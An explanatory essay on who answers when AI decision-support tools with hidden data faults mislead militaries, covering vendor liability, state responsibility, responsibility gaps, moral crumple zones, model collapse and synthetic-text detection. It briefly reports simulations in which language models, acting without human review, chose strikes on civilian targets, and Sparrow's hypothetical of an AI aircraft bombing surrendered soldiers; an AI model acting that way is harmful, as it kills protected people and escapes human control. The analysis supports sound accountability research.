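*The Guilty (Silicon) Mind* (2022), an article on blame in teams of people and machines, asks whether an unlawful act should lead to civil liability, where the usual remedy is compensation, or criminal liability, where it is usually imprisonment. The choice matters a great deal for vendors, because a company can owe compensation for a fault that nobody intended. Claims about defective products or neglected maintenance are normally civil, while knowingly assisting a crime can lead to prosecution. Special protections for military contractors can block some of these claims.

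In a claim for a defective product, the claimant has to show that the system was defective when the vendor delivered it and that the defect caused injury or damage. One wrong recommendation does not prove a defect, because even a well-made statistical model makes mistakes. Better evidence would be that ordinary checks would have exposed the intruder in the training traffic, or that the vendor did not warn about networks on which it had never tested the tool. The claimant may not have to prove carelessness, although claims about design and warnings often depend on what a reasonable maker would have done. If the armed force supplied and labelled the secret training data, the vendor can argue that the customer introduced the fault. If the only loss is late fuel deliveries, the claimant may have to rely on the contract, since product law mainly covers injuries and damage to property.

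A model that was sound at delivery can become unreliable as conditions change, and then negligent maintenance is the more natural claim. The claimant must show four things:

1. The vendor had a duty to maintain the model or warn about its decline, usually under a contract.
2. A reasonably careful vendor would have noticed the problem and acted.
3. This vendor did not.
4. Proper maintenance would have prevented the harm.

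Suppose three bases report that the tool now treats every night shift as an intrusion, and the vendor leaves the model unchanged for six months. The reports are evidence of what the vendor knew and when. A court could look at published practice to judge what a careful vendor would have done. In *Key Considerations for the Responsible Development and Fielding of Artificial Intelligence*, Horvitz, Young and colleagues (2021) give US national security agencies recommendations that cover early design, testing, monitoring and maintenance. They call these practices "a floor, rather than a ceiling". The recommendations do not bind a court, but a vendor that did less in 2026 than a government commission recommended in 2021 would need to explain why. The claim against the vendor is much weaker if the bases never reported the false alarms and secrecy rules kept the vendor from seeing the live data.

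Knowingly assisting a crime is the most serious accusation and the hardest to prove. A prosecutor generally has to show that someone committed a crime, that the vendor's help contributed substantially to it, and that the people who helped knew what they were assisting. The Rome Statute's main provision on aiding a crime also requires that they acted for the purpose of facilitating it. *Artificial Intelligence and Legal Liability* (2018) suggests that programmers might be liable if they knew a crime was a natural and probable consequence of their program. That would cover a company that kept supplying a tool after learning that its customer used it to select civilians for attack, but would rarely cover one whose training data was merely poor.

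Hidden faults create a further obstacle because they can protect both the commander and the vendor from prosecution. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) uses the example of a bank robbery to explain that common law generally makes accessories liable only if the crime goes ahead. A commander misled by a data fault may have committed no crime, in which case the vendor is not an accessory to one. A developer who deliberately corrupted the data could still be liable, because the law can treat someone who uses an innocent person to commit a crime as the main offender.

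Scharf and Bazzy try to lower this barrier by treating the AI as a "digital co-perpetrator" and its makers as accessories. They rely on the International Criminal Court's 2014 conviction of Germain Katanga, a Congolese militia leader who supplied weapons for an attack on the village of Bogoro. They read the judgment as giving more weight to contribution and awareness of risk than to intent. But the provision used against Katanga requires a group of persons with a common criminal purpose, and an accessory who shares that purpose or knows that the group intends to commit the crime. An armed force that made an honest mistake had no such purpose, and a model cannot be a member of the group because it is not a person.

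Scharf and Bazzy also argue that accessory liability would remove the incentive for developers to stay ignorant of how their systems work. But a test based on knowledge could strengthen that incentive, because a company that never measures its system's error rate cannot know it. They avoid this problem only where they extend liability to those who "should have known", which goes beyond the text of the statute.

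Two recent cases show that companies can face such accusations even when they are far from the battlefield. In Sweden, prosecutors accuse two former executives of Lundin Oil of complicity in war crimes during Sudan's civil war. They say the company asked the government to secure a potential oilfield, knowing that this meant taking the area by force, according to ThePrint. The men deny it. The trial opened in 2023 and became the longest in Swedish history, after an investigation that produced an 80,000-page report, according to *Swedish court to rule in December on oil execs*. The Stockholm court has since moved its judgment to February 17, 2027, according to Stockholms tingsrätt's *Judgment in the case concerning complicity in grave war crimes in Sudan* (2026). Holm (2025), in *Reparations for Corporate Involvement in War Crimes*, describes the case as part of a wider trend of attempts to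 hold companies criminally accountable for human rights abuses. A conviction would confirm that executives can be complicit from an office, but these executives allegedly knew what the army would do, which has no obvious parallel in a case where the data was bad by accident.

In the American case, thirteen people alleged that the network company Cisco helped China build a surveillance system that officials used to find and torture followers of the Falun Gong spiritual movement. Cisco denies wrongdoing and says it does not customise products for repression, according to Bloomberg Law's *Supreme Court Puts Curbs on Human-Rights Suits in Cisco Win*. In June 2026 the US Supreme Court ruled for the company by six votes to three. Mayer Brown's *Supreme Court Bars Creation of New Causes of Action* (2026) explains that courts cannot create new claims under the Alien Tort Statute, which foreign victims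 had used to sue over violations of international law. The court also held that a separate law on torture does not cover people who aid and abet torture. The ruling closes a route to compensation, but it does not decide that such assistance is acceptable or stop a prosecutor from bringing charges under a criminal statute.

### Objections to blaming vendors

Later decisions by other people do not automatically free a vendor of responsibility, because it sells the tool for people to rely on. A company that advertises faster decisions can hardly argue that analysts should have rechecked everything by hand. Vendors can point out that an integrator, an operator and a commander all stand between a labelling decision and a wrong order, and that any of them might have stopped the error. Scharf and Bazzy concede that causation is hard to prove when several systems and people interact, and that investigators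 may be unable to reconstruct a model that has changed since the event.

Responsibility within the company may be divided among so many people that no engineer did enough to deserve blame, which philosophers call the problem of many hands. This is a good argument against prosecuting junior staff, but a weaker one against making the company pay, because the company organised the work and could have appointed someone to check the whole system.

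A more serious objection is that the military controls the data and how the tool is used. It may label the secret examples, choose where to deploy the tool and refuse to let the vendor see how it performs. Unlike an ordinary consumer, it also has its own engineers, lawyers and testers, and it can reject a system that fails its trials. Blaming the vendor for everything would let the military buy carelessly without answering for the consequences.

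This objection limits vendor accountability but does not remove it. Each party can answer for the choices it controlled at the time, so a vendor would answer for its own training data but not for an equipment list that the base forgot to update. The buyer's expertise helps only if the vendor discloses what the experts need to know. If a company knows that its model fails on older networks and leaves this out of the test report, the customer's skill does not excuse the company. A long list of vague warnings should not excuse it either, because it moves blame to the operator without helping them spot a bad alert.

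Finally, firms may leave the military market or charge much more if they face large claims for harms they cannot predict. Small companies would probably leave first, since they have less money to defend a lawsuit, and the armed forces would then depend on a few large suppliers. The Pentagon's rapid replacement of Anthropic's models suggests that several companies want this business, but we can infer little from it about how many would stay if they had to pay for bad recommendations. Narrower rules would reduce the risk of firms leaving, because a vendor can price or insure a duty to check its training data and report known faults much more easily than an open-ended duty to answer for every result. Some departures might be useful, if the companies that leave are those that cannot explain what their models learned from.

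## The views that the institution should answer, or that no one fairly can

Commanders and vendors can both have a good excuse for the same wrong recommendation. The commander may have had no reason to suspect the data, and the vendor may never have seen the network on which the tool failed. Some writers therefore hold the state and its armed force responsible, because they bought the tool, staffed the unit and decided how much testing to pay for. Others argue that sometimes nobody deserves the blame for what a learning system does, and that this is a reason to restrict the use of such systems.

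### What the armed force decides

An analyst who has thirty seconds to review each alert did not choose that limit. Someone at headquarters decided how many analysts to employ, how often to retest the tool and whether to create a way to report false alarms. Those decisions affect every alert, but an inquiry into one incident can easily miss them.

In *Bad, mad, and cooked*, Devitt draws on the political scientist Neta Crawford, who separates genuine accidents from harm that an organisation's rules, training and procedures keep producing, and from harm that planners foresee and accept as a military necessity. Crawford argues that armed forces wrongly treat the recurring harm as accidental and blame individual soldiers when civilians suffer disproportionately. By her test, a false alarm caused by a freak equipment failure is an accident, but the organisation is at fault if the same alarm comes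 back every week because nobody at the base can report it.

Critics reply that an organisation cannot be a moral agent because it cannot feel guilt or shame. This may be a good reason not to call an armed force wicked, but an organisation can still explain itself, pay compensation and change its procedures.

The choice of model is also an institutional decision. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (Drinkall, 2025) reports 90 simulated crises in which three language models, all since superseded, chose military actions. Llama 3.1 chose an average of 3.47 strikes on civilian targets per simulation, and Gemini 2.5 chose 0.90. The models acted without human review, so the figures do not predict how a supervised tool would perform, but they do show that an official who picks one model over another may also be picking a level of risk, perhaps without knowing it. If an armed force lets its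 users pick the model, as Maven does for some applications, that permission is also an institutional decision.

Oxford Political Review's *Who Is to Blame for the Doings of the Death Machine?* extends the argument to political leaders, using the example of a Soviet early-warning system that in 1983 mistook sunlight reflected from clouds for an American missile launch. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, judged the alarm false, partly because a real first strike would probably have involved hundreds of missiles. If he had passed the warning on and war had followed, the essay argues, historians would have blamed the leaders who adopted and authorised a doctrine of retaliation, not Petrov. That seems right, but the case also shows that an operator can catch a bad recommendation when he knows something the system does not take into account.

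### Compensation without personal guilt

International law already has rules for holding a state responsible. The International Law Commission, a United Nations body, set them out in 2001. A state commits a wrongful act when conduct that counts as its own breaks one of its international obligations. What soldiers and officials do in their official role counts as the state's conduct, even if they exceed their orders. Additional Protocol I makes a party to a conflict responsible for all acts by members of its armed forces. A private vendor's conduct usually does not count as the state's unless the state directs or controls it, but the military's decision to use the vendor's tool does.

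A state can be held responsible without proof of a guilty mind, unless the rule it broke requires one. This suits hidden data faults, where several small failures can add up. Suppose that before an unlawful strike, a clerk left a record out of date, a procurement office skipped a trial and an analyst rushed a check. Each may not have done enough to be convicted of a crime, but all three acted for the state, so the state owes full reparation. That can include restoring what was lost, paying compensation and apologising.

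Oxford Political Review cites a claims commission, set up after the 1998–2000 war between Eritrea and Ethiopia, that awarded Ethiopia $1.5 million for deaths and injuries from landmines. The commission held Eritrea responsible even though nobody was supervising the mines when they went off. But it existed only because both governments had agreed to it in their peace settlement, and civilians harmed in other wars seldom have a court where they can claim compensation.

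State responsibility also requires a breach of international law. If the law requires only feasible checks and the armed force made them, a strike on the wrong building may be lawful. Lawyers disagree about how far an honest and reasonable mistake excuses the state. The law professor Rebecca Crootof has proposed closing this gap with "war torts", under which states would pay for civilian harm in armed conflict whether or not the act was lawful.

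*Military Artificial Intelligence and the Principle of Distinction* (2022) suggests that if states ever field weapons that can change their own rules of operation beyond a set framework, those weapons should be treated like organs of the state, so that their conduct counts as the state's own. Decision-support systems hardly need this rule because the officer who acts on the recommendation is already an organ of the state.

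These rules are little help when an armed force harms only itself. If the commander wrongly disconnects the base's own server, no other state has a claim, so the institution would answer to its auditors, inspectors and the legislature. Even when a state pays compensation, the money comes from taxpayers, and the official who skipped the trial loses nothing unless the armed force takes action. Institutional responsibility works best alongside individual discipline, since otherwise it can become another way to avoid naming anyone.

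### The accountability surface

*The Accountability Surface of Militaries Using Automated Technologies* (Holland Michel, 2024) offers a way to examine an institution before anything goes wrong. It adapts the computer security term "attack surface", which means the extent to which a system is open to hacking. The accountability surface is the degree to which the people involved in using force can be held to account for undue harm. Holland Michel says armed forces should ask whether each new tool will expand or shrink that surface, even if the tool is simple and a person stays in charge.

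He expects most automation to reduce the responsibility that people can fairly be assigned. Many people contribute to a military decision, and each is normally answerable for their part. When software does some of their work, its users may be unable to detect its errors, in which case it would be unreasonable to blame them. The engineers also have an excuse if they acted in good faith and did not know of the fault. A false detection can then lead planners to overrate a target and commanders to send forces against it, and each of them can point to the faulty input. Adding more human checks may not help, because it can make it harder to work out who was responsible.

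This argument is weakest where it excuses the engineers. Holland Michel writes that nobody can be blamed for missing "a problem that no one knew about", but people can be negligent for failing to look, as a developer would be if they skipped routine checks on the training data. Whether automation reduces what people can be held accountable for therefore depends partly on what the armed force requires them to find out.

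His remedies are mostly for the institution. It should list how the tool and its users might fail, decide in advance who would answer for each failure, and plan for failures not on the list. It should also publish as much of this as it can, because he doubts that secret accountability procedures work. He also says that military accountability was already poor before AI, so matching the existing standard is not enough.

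### The argument that learning machines leave nobody in control

The idea of a responsibility gap goes back to Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*. He argues as follows:

1. People are fairly responsible for an outcome only if they had control, which means that they knew the relevant facts and could freely choose between alternatives.
2. With an ordinary machine, the manual gives the operator control by specifying what the machine will do. The operator answers for the results while the machine behaves as specified, and the manufacturer answers when it does not.
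3. A learning machine changes its behaviour during use. If it is a neural network, nobody can simply read off what it has learned, so neither the operator nor the manufacturer can reliably predict what it will do.
4. For a growing class of machine actions, therefore, nobody has enough control to answer for them.
5. Society depends on such machines too much to give them up, so law and moral practice have to deal with the gap.

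One of his examples for the manual is a candle. If a house burns down while the owner is using the candle normally, the owner is responsible, but if the candle explodes, the maker is. His example for the gap is a lift that learns traffic patterns in an office tower and one day strands an executive on the 34th floor for half an hour. The maker could not have predicted this, and nobody in the building told the lift to do it.

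Human approval changes how the premise about control applies, but not the premise itself. An analyst who can reject an alert may still lack the facts needed to choose well. Matthias considered having an expert check every output, but dismissed the idea because the machines he had in mind were built for places with no expert. He also thought supervision impossible when a machine works too fast or has more information than its operator. An analyst can partly supervise the network-defence tool, by investigating one alert properly, but could never read the 100,000 events behind the day's alerts.

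The premise about learning is weaker for many military tools, because their models stay fixed between updates. Testers can examine a model while it is fixed, and the armed force can delay an update until they finish. Engineers can also inspect more of a neural network's workings than they could in 2004, though an analyst cannot do this for a live alert. Even a fixed model becomes less predictable when its surroundings change, so some of the difficulty remains.

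The conclusion that nobody can fairly answer is the most doubtful step, because people often answer for accepting a known risk without knowing when it will cause harm. Matthias objects that a good statistical record does not guarantee that the machine will avoid a particular error. But a vendor who knows that one alert in twelve is genuine can tell the customer so, even without knowing which one. Matthias allows that a lift maker might be responsible for selling a lift without proper warnings. The Irish Times (2023) later reported him as saying that closing the responsibility gap means tackling companies such as Google and Apple.

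Criminal law has a similar accountability gap. Justice in Conflict's *Algorithms, Automation and Accountability* (2025) explains that unpredictable behaviour by a machine makes it harder to prove that a commander or programmer had the required intent, knowledge or recklessness.

*Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* disputes the claims that autonomous systems must create a responsibility gap and that such a gap is always a problem. Matthias's paper offers some support for the second objection. He notes that when a Mars rover falls into a hole through nobody's fault, society blames no one and shares the cost. An armed force could do the same for an unforeseeable false alarm, provided it still explained what happened and paid anyone it harmed.

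### The argument from just war

In *Killer Robots*, Sparrow (2007) draws the stronger conclusion that using weapons with advanced autonomy would be unethical. He imagines an AI-controlled aircraft that deliberately bombs soldiers who have laid down their weapons. The aircraft has not malfunctioned or misread its orders, but it may have calculated that guarding prisoners would take too many resources. He then asks who could stand trial for the bombing.

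The table gives his premises and how each fares if a person approves every recommendation.

| Sparrow's premise | With human approval |
|---|---|
| In a just war, someone must be able to answer for each death. | It still holds for strikes, but a wrongly disconnected server seldom kills anyone. |
| Programmers cannot fairly answer for choices they could neither predict nor control, or for limits they disclosed. | It still holds, because a later approval does not change what the programmers knew. It never covered negligence. |
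| A commander cannot fairly answer for targets that a machine really chose. | It mostly fails, because the commander chooses. It regains force if the commander had only the machine's information. |
| A machine cannot answer, because it cannot suffer and so nobody can punish it. | It still holds. |
| Nobody else could answer. | It is doubtful, because operators, integrators, data owners and the state also made choices. |

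Sparrow supports the demand for a responsible person by appealing to respect. He argues that killing people when nobody can answer for their deaths treats them like vermin. He accepts that accidents in war sometimes leave nobody to blame, and objects only to weapons that typically have this result. He compares these weapons to child soldiers, who act too independently for their commanders to control them fully but are too young to bear the blame.

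Sparrow wrote that human approval would avoid the problem in the short to medium term, although he expected faster combat and vulnerable radio links to push armed forces towards giving it up. He also recognised that approval may not be enough, using the example of a fighter pilot who sees icons that an AI system has labelled as friend or foe and fires because of a wrong label. He asked whether the pilot is responsible but did not answer. The answer probably depends on whether the pilot had another way to identify the aircraft and time to use it.

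In *Autonomous weapons and distributed responsibility*, Schulzke replies to Sparrow that the military chain of command can resolve the problem because it already distributes responsibility across ranks. This answers the claim that no one is left to blame, but it works only if superiors accept their share instead of leaving it with the pilot.

### The moral crumple zone

When responsibility is unclear, the person closest to the accident may get all the blame. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, compares that person to a car's crumple zone, which collapses in a crash to protect the driver. Blaming an operator who had little control over the technology protects the technology's reputation.

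Her fullest example is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979. A relief valve opened as designed but then jammed open, and cooling water drained away. Nothing in the control room showed the water level directly, so the operators judged it from another tank, which remained full. They thought there was too much water, so they shut off the emergency pumps. More than a third of the uranium core melted. Within two weeks, the *Los Angeles Times* blamed human error in a front-page headline.

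Elish acknowledges that the operators made the accident worse. But other people had designed the display, and the managers had kept the reactor running for weeks despite problems with a clogged pipe. She argues that news coverage concentrated on the operators' actions and treated these other decisions as background.

The same thing could easily happen with a military recommendation. The analyst's click is recorded with a name and a time, while the decision to hide uncertain alerts may be two years old and hard to find in a settings file. The analyst is also easier to discipline than a supplier the armed force depends on. Elish begins her article with a self-driving Uber car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. At the time, it was unclear whether the safety driver would face charges. Prosecutors later decided not to charge the company, and the driver pleaded guilty to endangerment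 in 2023.

The concept gives investigators a reason to find out what an operator could see and change before they decide how much blame the operator deserves. It does not prove that the operator is innocent. Reports said that the Uber driver had been streaming a television show, and an analyst who ignores a clear contradiction also deserves some blame.

### Whether human warfare already has the same gap

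The international lawyer Kevin Jon Heller (2023) thinks critics hold machines to a standard that human soldiers do not meet. A soldier who attacks a vehicle in the honest belief that it is an enemy tank commits no war crime, and neither does one whose normally reliable missile malfunctions and kills civilians. If nobody is criminally responsible for these deaths, he argues, similar deaths caused by an autonomous weapon are no special reason to reject it. In his view, a gap in criminal responsibility should worry people only if it is larger than the one that exists with human soldiers alone. Heller expects autonomous weapons eventually to identify targets better than people do, which would mean fewer mistakes for which nobody is criminally responsible.

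Marta Bo, a researcher in international law, agrees that the gap exists but does not think it is inevitable. She attributes it partly to the law's focus on intended harm and partly to governments' lack of will to investigate other harm. Calling something a mistake can hide failures that the armed force could have corrected. She cites an account of air strikes in which the targeting staff blame pressure from the commander, the commander blames the intelligence, and everyone can believe that someone else was at fault. AI would involve more people and create more excuses.

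She also doubts that anyone can make Heller's comparison. Armed forces publish little about how often people misidentify targets, and an accuracy rate from test data may not hold in a new conflict. More fundamentally, people and software usually work together. If analysts labelled the training data badly and an operator then accepted the resulting alert, it makes little sense to call the error either human or mechanical. Bo calls an operator's mistake a "forced error" when earlier parts of the system made it unavoidable.

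Heller (2025), in *The Fetishization of “the Human” in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons*, responds mainly to concerns about accuracy. He accepts that poor training data is a serious problem, but says that human soldiers also have biases and that their training cannot cover every situation either. He adds that automation bias does harm only when the machine is wrong, and that when it is right the greater danger is a person who ignores it. He concludes that people should stay in the loop only when the machine is untrustworthy. But if the data has a hidden fault, nobody knows whether the machine can be trusted. Heller does not return to the accountability gap.

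Part of the disagreement is about how to measure that gap. Suppose analysts without a tool wrongly disconnect 100 servers a year, and investigators can identify someone at fault in 40 cases. With the tool, analysts wrongly disconnect 50, and investigators can identify someone at fault in five. Errors for which nobody answers have fallen from 60 to 45, so Heller could say that the gap has shrunk. But they have risen from 60 to 90 percent of all errors, so a base that suffers an error is much less likely to learn who caused it. Heller is right that the fall in errors matters, but the armed force still has to explain the ones that remain. Bo's call to reform the rules is compatible with using the more accurate tool.

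### Proposed limits on use

Writers who accept the responsibility gap do not all want a ban. Matthias thought giving up learning machines was unrealistic. Sparrow considers it unethical to deploy autonomous weapons unless someone can be responsible for their decisions.

Others would let armed forces use autonomous weapons if someone agrees in advance to answer for them. Chomanski (2023), in *A Moral Bind?*, describes a proposal by Mariarosaria Taddeo and Alexander Blanchard to allow such a weapon only if a person accepts responsibility beforehand for actions that nobody could foresee. Champagne and Tonkens (2015), in *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, would give this duty to the holder of a prestigious office, who would accept the risk of blame in return for the status. *Accountability for the Taking of Human Life with LAWS in War* calls for a mechanism to assign accountability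 when individual blame, forensic evidence and politics fail to.

Such agreements guarantee that someone will answer for the system, but they do not give that person any more control over it. They could create a voluntary moral crumple zone at a higher rank. They would be fairer if the person who signed could also order tests, see the results and refuse to deploy the system.

The ICRC asks for legal limits on the weapons themselves. It set out its position in May 2021 and has repeated it since. It wants states to adopt binding rules that:

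- prohibit autonomous weapons whose effects people cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain;
- prohibit autonomous weapons that target people;
- restrict all other autonomous weapons to objects that are military by nature, and to situations where civilians are not present;
- limit how long, over what area and on what scale these weapons operate, with people able to supervise them and switch them off in time.

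In 2023, the ICRC's president and the UN Secretary-General jointly urged states to conclude a treaty on autonomous weapons by 2026. The proposed rules would not cover a tool that only makes recommendations. For decision-support systems, the ICRC has asked states to preserve human control and judgement in decisions that put people at risk, but has not called for a general ban.

A similar limit for decision support could depend on whether mistakes are reversible. An armed force might let analysts act quickly on advice to disconnect a server that they can reconnect within minutes, but require independent evidence before anyone fires on the basis of a radar label. This would leave some responsibility gaps, but not for the worst harms.

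### The four questions that divide the views

The disagreements about who should answer come down largely to four questions of fact:

1. **Could anyone have foreseen the fault?** The responsibility gap is widest if nobody could. If routine checks on the training data would have found it, the developer has a weak excuse, and so does an armed force that never asked for the checks.
2. **Could the user have caught it?** Blaming the operator or commander is fair only if they had the time, the information and the authority to reject the recommendation.
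3. **Can investigators trace it?** If the records show only the final click, the operator is likely to take the blame for faults that began with the data owner, the developer or the integrator.
4. **Can anyone enforce the consequences against those who caused it?** A vendor may be plainly at fault and still be protected by its contract or by law, and a state may owe compensation that no court can order it to pay.

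## What happens when models train on their own output

Researchers have described how model collapse develops and can estimate how fast, so it is one of the easier data faults to foresee. A developer who trains successive versions of a tool on its own output therefore has a weaker excuse than one whose tool fails against an enemy tactic nobody has seen before. It is much less clear whether armed forces have this problem in practice.

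The loop can start without anyone planning it. Busy analysts might accept most of the network-defence tool's labels unchecked, and the developer might then train next year's version on everything they accepted. The files would list this data as analyst-approved, even though most of it was the old model's output.

### How rare cases disappear

Every version of a model learns from a limited sample. Suppose 1 percent of intrusions use an unusual method, and the developer trains the next version on 100 examples generated by the current one. Each example has a 99 percent chance of showing some other method, so the chance that all 100 do is 0.99^100, or about 37 percent. In that case, the new model has no examples of the unusual method to learn from and cannot reproduce it. If the developer also discards the older data and trains each later version only on the latest output, which researchers call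 full replacement, no later version can reproduce the method either.

A larger sample only moves the problem to rarer cases. Among 1,000 examples, a method with a 1 percent share will almost certainly appear, but one with a 0.1 percent share will still be missing about 37 percent of the time. If a method with a 1 percent share happens to appear twice in 100 examples, the next model learns a share of 2 percent, but the share keeps drifting at random from there. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (Xie and Hu, 2026) describes how a purely synthetic loop ends with a model that produces only one outcome. Each outcome's chance of being the one that remains equals its original share, so a method that starts at 1 percent has a 99 percent chance of disappearing.

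Besides sampling error, a model can introduce error by being too simple for the data and smoothing over its detail. For example, if one shift at a base logs in at 8 a.m. and another at 8 p.m., a model that describes login times with a single average would place most logins around 2 p.m., when nobody arrives. The next version, trained on that output, would have no trace of the two real shifts in its data. Even a model that could represent both shifts may fit the data poorly, because training is imperfect.

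Each version of a model trained on the previous version's output learns its errors as if they were facts and then adds its own. Developers can speed this up by setting a language model to choose its most probable words when it generates the training data. They often do this to make the answers more consistent, but it also removes unusual answers before the next round of training.

### What fresh real data does

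Developers can slow or stop the process by adding real data in each round. Khelifa, Turner and Venkataramanan (2026), in *Quantifying Error Propagation and Model Collapse in Diffusion Models*, describe the training data as a mixture:

q = α × p(real) + (1 − α) × p(model)

Here p(real) is the true pattern of the data, p(model) is the pattern in the current model's output, and α is the share of fresh real data. The next version learns from the mixture, q. If α is zero, the developer is using full replacement.

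A second illustration shows what the formula means for a rare class of intrusion. The rate of loss is invented: each version reproduces the class only 80 percent as often as it appeared in the training data. Let r be the share of the class in the training mixture, divided by its true share. Then:

r(next) = α + (1 − α) × 0.8 × r

With no real data, r, the class's frequency in the training mixture relative to its true rate, falls by a fifth each round and reaches about 11 percent after ten rounds. With 10 percent fresh real data, it settles at 0.1 ÷ (1 − 0.72), or about 36 percent. With 50 percent, it settles at 0.5 ÷ (1 − 0.4), or about 83 percent. The model's own output would contain the class even less often, at about 29 percent of its true rate in the first of these two cases and 67 percent in the second. Fresh data therefore keeps the class from vanishing, but even an equal mix of real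 and generated data leaves it under-represented.

Real data also dilutes old mistakes. Khelifa and colleagues studied diffusion models, which generate images and other data by gradually removing noise. They measured the distance between a model's output and reality, and found that an error's contribution to it is multiplied by (1 − α)^(2n) after n rounds, where α is the share of real data in each round of training. After ten rounds, about 12 percent of the error's effect remains if α is 10 percent, and about a millionth remains if α is 50 percent. This holds only while each version's own errors are small. If every round adds new errors of similar size, the distance never falls to zero.

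They also ran 20 rounds on simulated data. With 10 percent fresh data, the output scattered further from the true pattern each round. With 50 percent it spread somewhat but kept its structure, and with 90 percent it stayed stable. The scattering differs from the usual description of collapse as a loss of variety.

### The founding studies

Shumailov, Gal and colleagues (2024) made the term "model collapse" widely known with *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*. They trained a language model of 125 million parameters, small even then, on Wikipedia articles, and trained each later version on text generated by the previous one. When they prompted the models with a passage about medieval church towers, the ninth generation produced a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours. They found the same loss of rare content in two simpler kinds of generative model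 and called the damage irreversible. However, when they kept 10 percent of the original data in each round, the language model deteriorated only slightly.

In a 2024 machine-learning conference paper, Quentin Bertrand and colleagues proved that repeated retraining can remain stable if the first model is good enough and the share of real data is large enough. In one test, a generator of face photographs produced visibly damaged pictures after repeated training on its own output alone. When trained on half real and half generated pictures, it did about as well as a model retrained only on real ones.

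Matthias Gerstgrasser and colleagues changed a different part of the procedure. In the same year, they pointed out that developers do not have to throw old data away, and they compared full replacement with accumulation, in which each new batch joins all the earlier ones. For a simple statistical model that fits a straight-line relationship, they could calculate the result exactly enough to compare the two:

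- Under replacement, the error after n rounds is n times the error of the first model.
- Under accumulation, it never exceeds about 1.64 times the error of the first model.

Accumulation limits the error because the earlier batches dilute each new one. When the pool contains n equal batches, the newest makes up 1/n of it, so its random noise adds 1/n² of the starting value to the squared error. The total, 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 and so on, never exceeds 1.65 times the starting value. After ten rounds, the squared error is ten times its starting value under replacement and about 1.55 times under accumulation. Their experiments with small language models and generators of images and molecules showed a similar pattern.

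### Why the results differ

These studies mostly tested different procedures, so they can seem to contradict each other. *Can Generative Artificial Intelligence Survive Data Contamination* (Wang, Niu and Li, 2026) sorts the earlier work in a way that makes this clear. The table adapts its account.

| What the developer does each round | Usual result |
|---|---|
| Trains only on the latest synthetic data | Collapse |
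| Puts back a little of the same original data | Slower decline, sometimes still ending in collapse |
| Keeps a large share of the original data | Stable if the first model was good |
| Keeps all old data and adds synthetic data | Error grows at first but stays limited, under certain conditions |
| Keeps all old data and adds both synthetic and fresh real data | Continued improvement, at a speed that depends on the share of real data |

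If the first sample of real data happened to miss the unusual intrusion method, reusing that sample in every training round cannot restore it, but a fresh sample might contain it.

Wang and colleagues analysed the case in the table's last row, which most closely resembles how data builds up on the internet. They proved that the model's error shrinks at least as fast as t^(−min(p, α)), ignoring a small correction when p and α are equal. Here t is the number of rounds, α is again the share of real data, and p describes how quickly the model would improve on purely real data. If p = 0.5 and 60 percent of the data is real, halving the guaranteed error takes four times as many rounds, the same as with no synthetic data. With 10 percent real data, it takes 1,024 times as many. No developer will train a thousand versions of a network-defence tool, so such a guarantee can be mathematically sound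 but of little practical use.

The proof assumes that the real data is a fair sample of the world. Wang and colleagues show that if the data has a constant bias, the model converges on that biased picture. A developer who keeps adding real traffic from a network with a hidden intruder would avoid collapse but still end up with a tool that treats the intruder as normal. The model recovers only if someone steadily corrects the bias in the new samples.

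It also assumes that the world stays the same, which is a bigger problem for armed forces. Keeping all the old data protects against collapse, but some of that data becomes misleading when malware and enemy behaviour change. A developer who deletes old data to keep up may lose the only real examples of rare attacks. Neither choice is always right, so an investigator would want to know whether the developer considered both risks.

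Developers can also check synthetic data before using it. Wang and colleagues cite 2025 research which found that good enough verification can reduce collapse. Verification adds information from outside the loop, such as a technician's discovery of malware on a server. A hurried analyst who clicks "accept" adds none, so the developer should record how someone checked a label as well as who approved it. The loop is much harder to break for forecasts because they often lack any ground truth.

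### When useful clues vanish before training

Collapse can also remove information that the model needs to recognise a case. Many systems start with more variables than they can use, so engineers rank the variables and keep the most informative. A network-defence tool might record a thousand details about each connection and keep 50. *Screening Collapse under Recursive Synthetic Data* (Zhang and Chen, 2026) examines the effects of basing this ranking on labels from an earlier model.

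Zhang and Chen used a data set with 71 biological samples and 4,088 measurements of gene activity for each. One model labelled the samples, the next learned from those labels and produced new ones, and so on. They then selected genes using three common ranking methods and repeated the experiment with 100 random divisions of the data. Over successive rounds, the selected genes differed more and more from those they would have selected using the real labels. Predictions became worse even when the final model received the real labels, because the selection had already left out the useful genes.

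Keeping real labels for half the samples generally helped. Accumulating all the earlier data worked better for two ranking methods, but with the third it preserved the right genes less reliably. Accumulation can also fail completely if the pooled labels rank an irrelevant variable above a useful one, in which case more data only makes the developer more certain of the wrong ranking.

In the theory's simplest case, a tool that keeps 50 of 1,000 variables loses on average at least 95 percent of the useful signal after many rounds of full replacement, which is no better than picking the variables at random. The calculation assumes unrelated variables and a very simple model, so it shows how the loss can happen but doesn't predict its size in a real tool. Such a loss can also make faults harder to trace, because an investigator who examines only the finished model will see the 50 variables it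 uses and may never learn that a better one was among the other 950.

### Detecting synthetic text

Developers could remove synthetic data or limit its share if they could reliably identify it. This is difficult because generated text often reads well. *SynthSentry* (Myakala, Namburi and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier research in which models remained fluent after their factual accuracy had started to fall. It therefore proposes screening a whole collection of text before training, using three signs: a narrower vocabulary, fewer rare word combinations, and unusually close agreement between several language models about how predictable each document is.

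The early results are promising, but each test used only 12 generated and 12 human documents. Given one of each, the score ranked them correctly in 82 to 96 percent of cases, depending on which model had written the generated text. These figures exclude scoring models from the same family as the generator. None of the text came from repeated self-training, so the tests do not show whether the method can distinguish a tenth-generation text from a first-generation one.

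False alarms are a particular concern for military text because much of it follows rigid formats, and repetitive human writing can look generated. When Myakala and colleagues aimed for a false-alarm rate of 5 percent, their first method wrongly flagged 21 percent of clean legal, clinical and encyclopedic samples. Setting the threshold with a separate collection of clean text lowered the rate to between 4 and 7 percent. They had produced most of those samples from templates, so the rates for real documents may differ. An armed force could adapt the method using reports written before language models were common, but a vendor without access to such reports could not.

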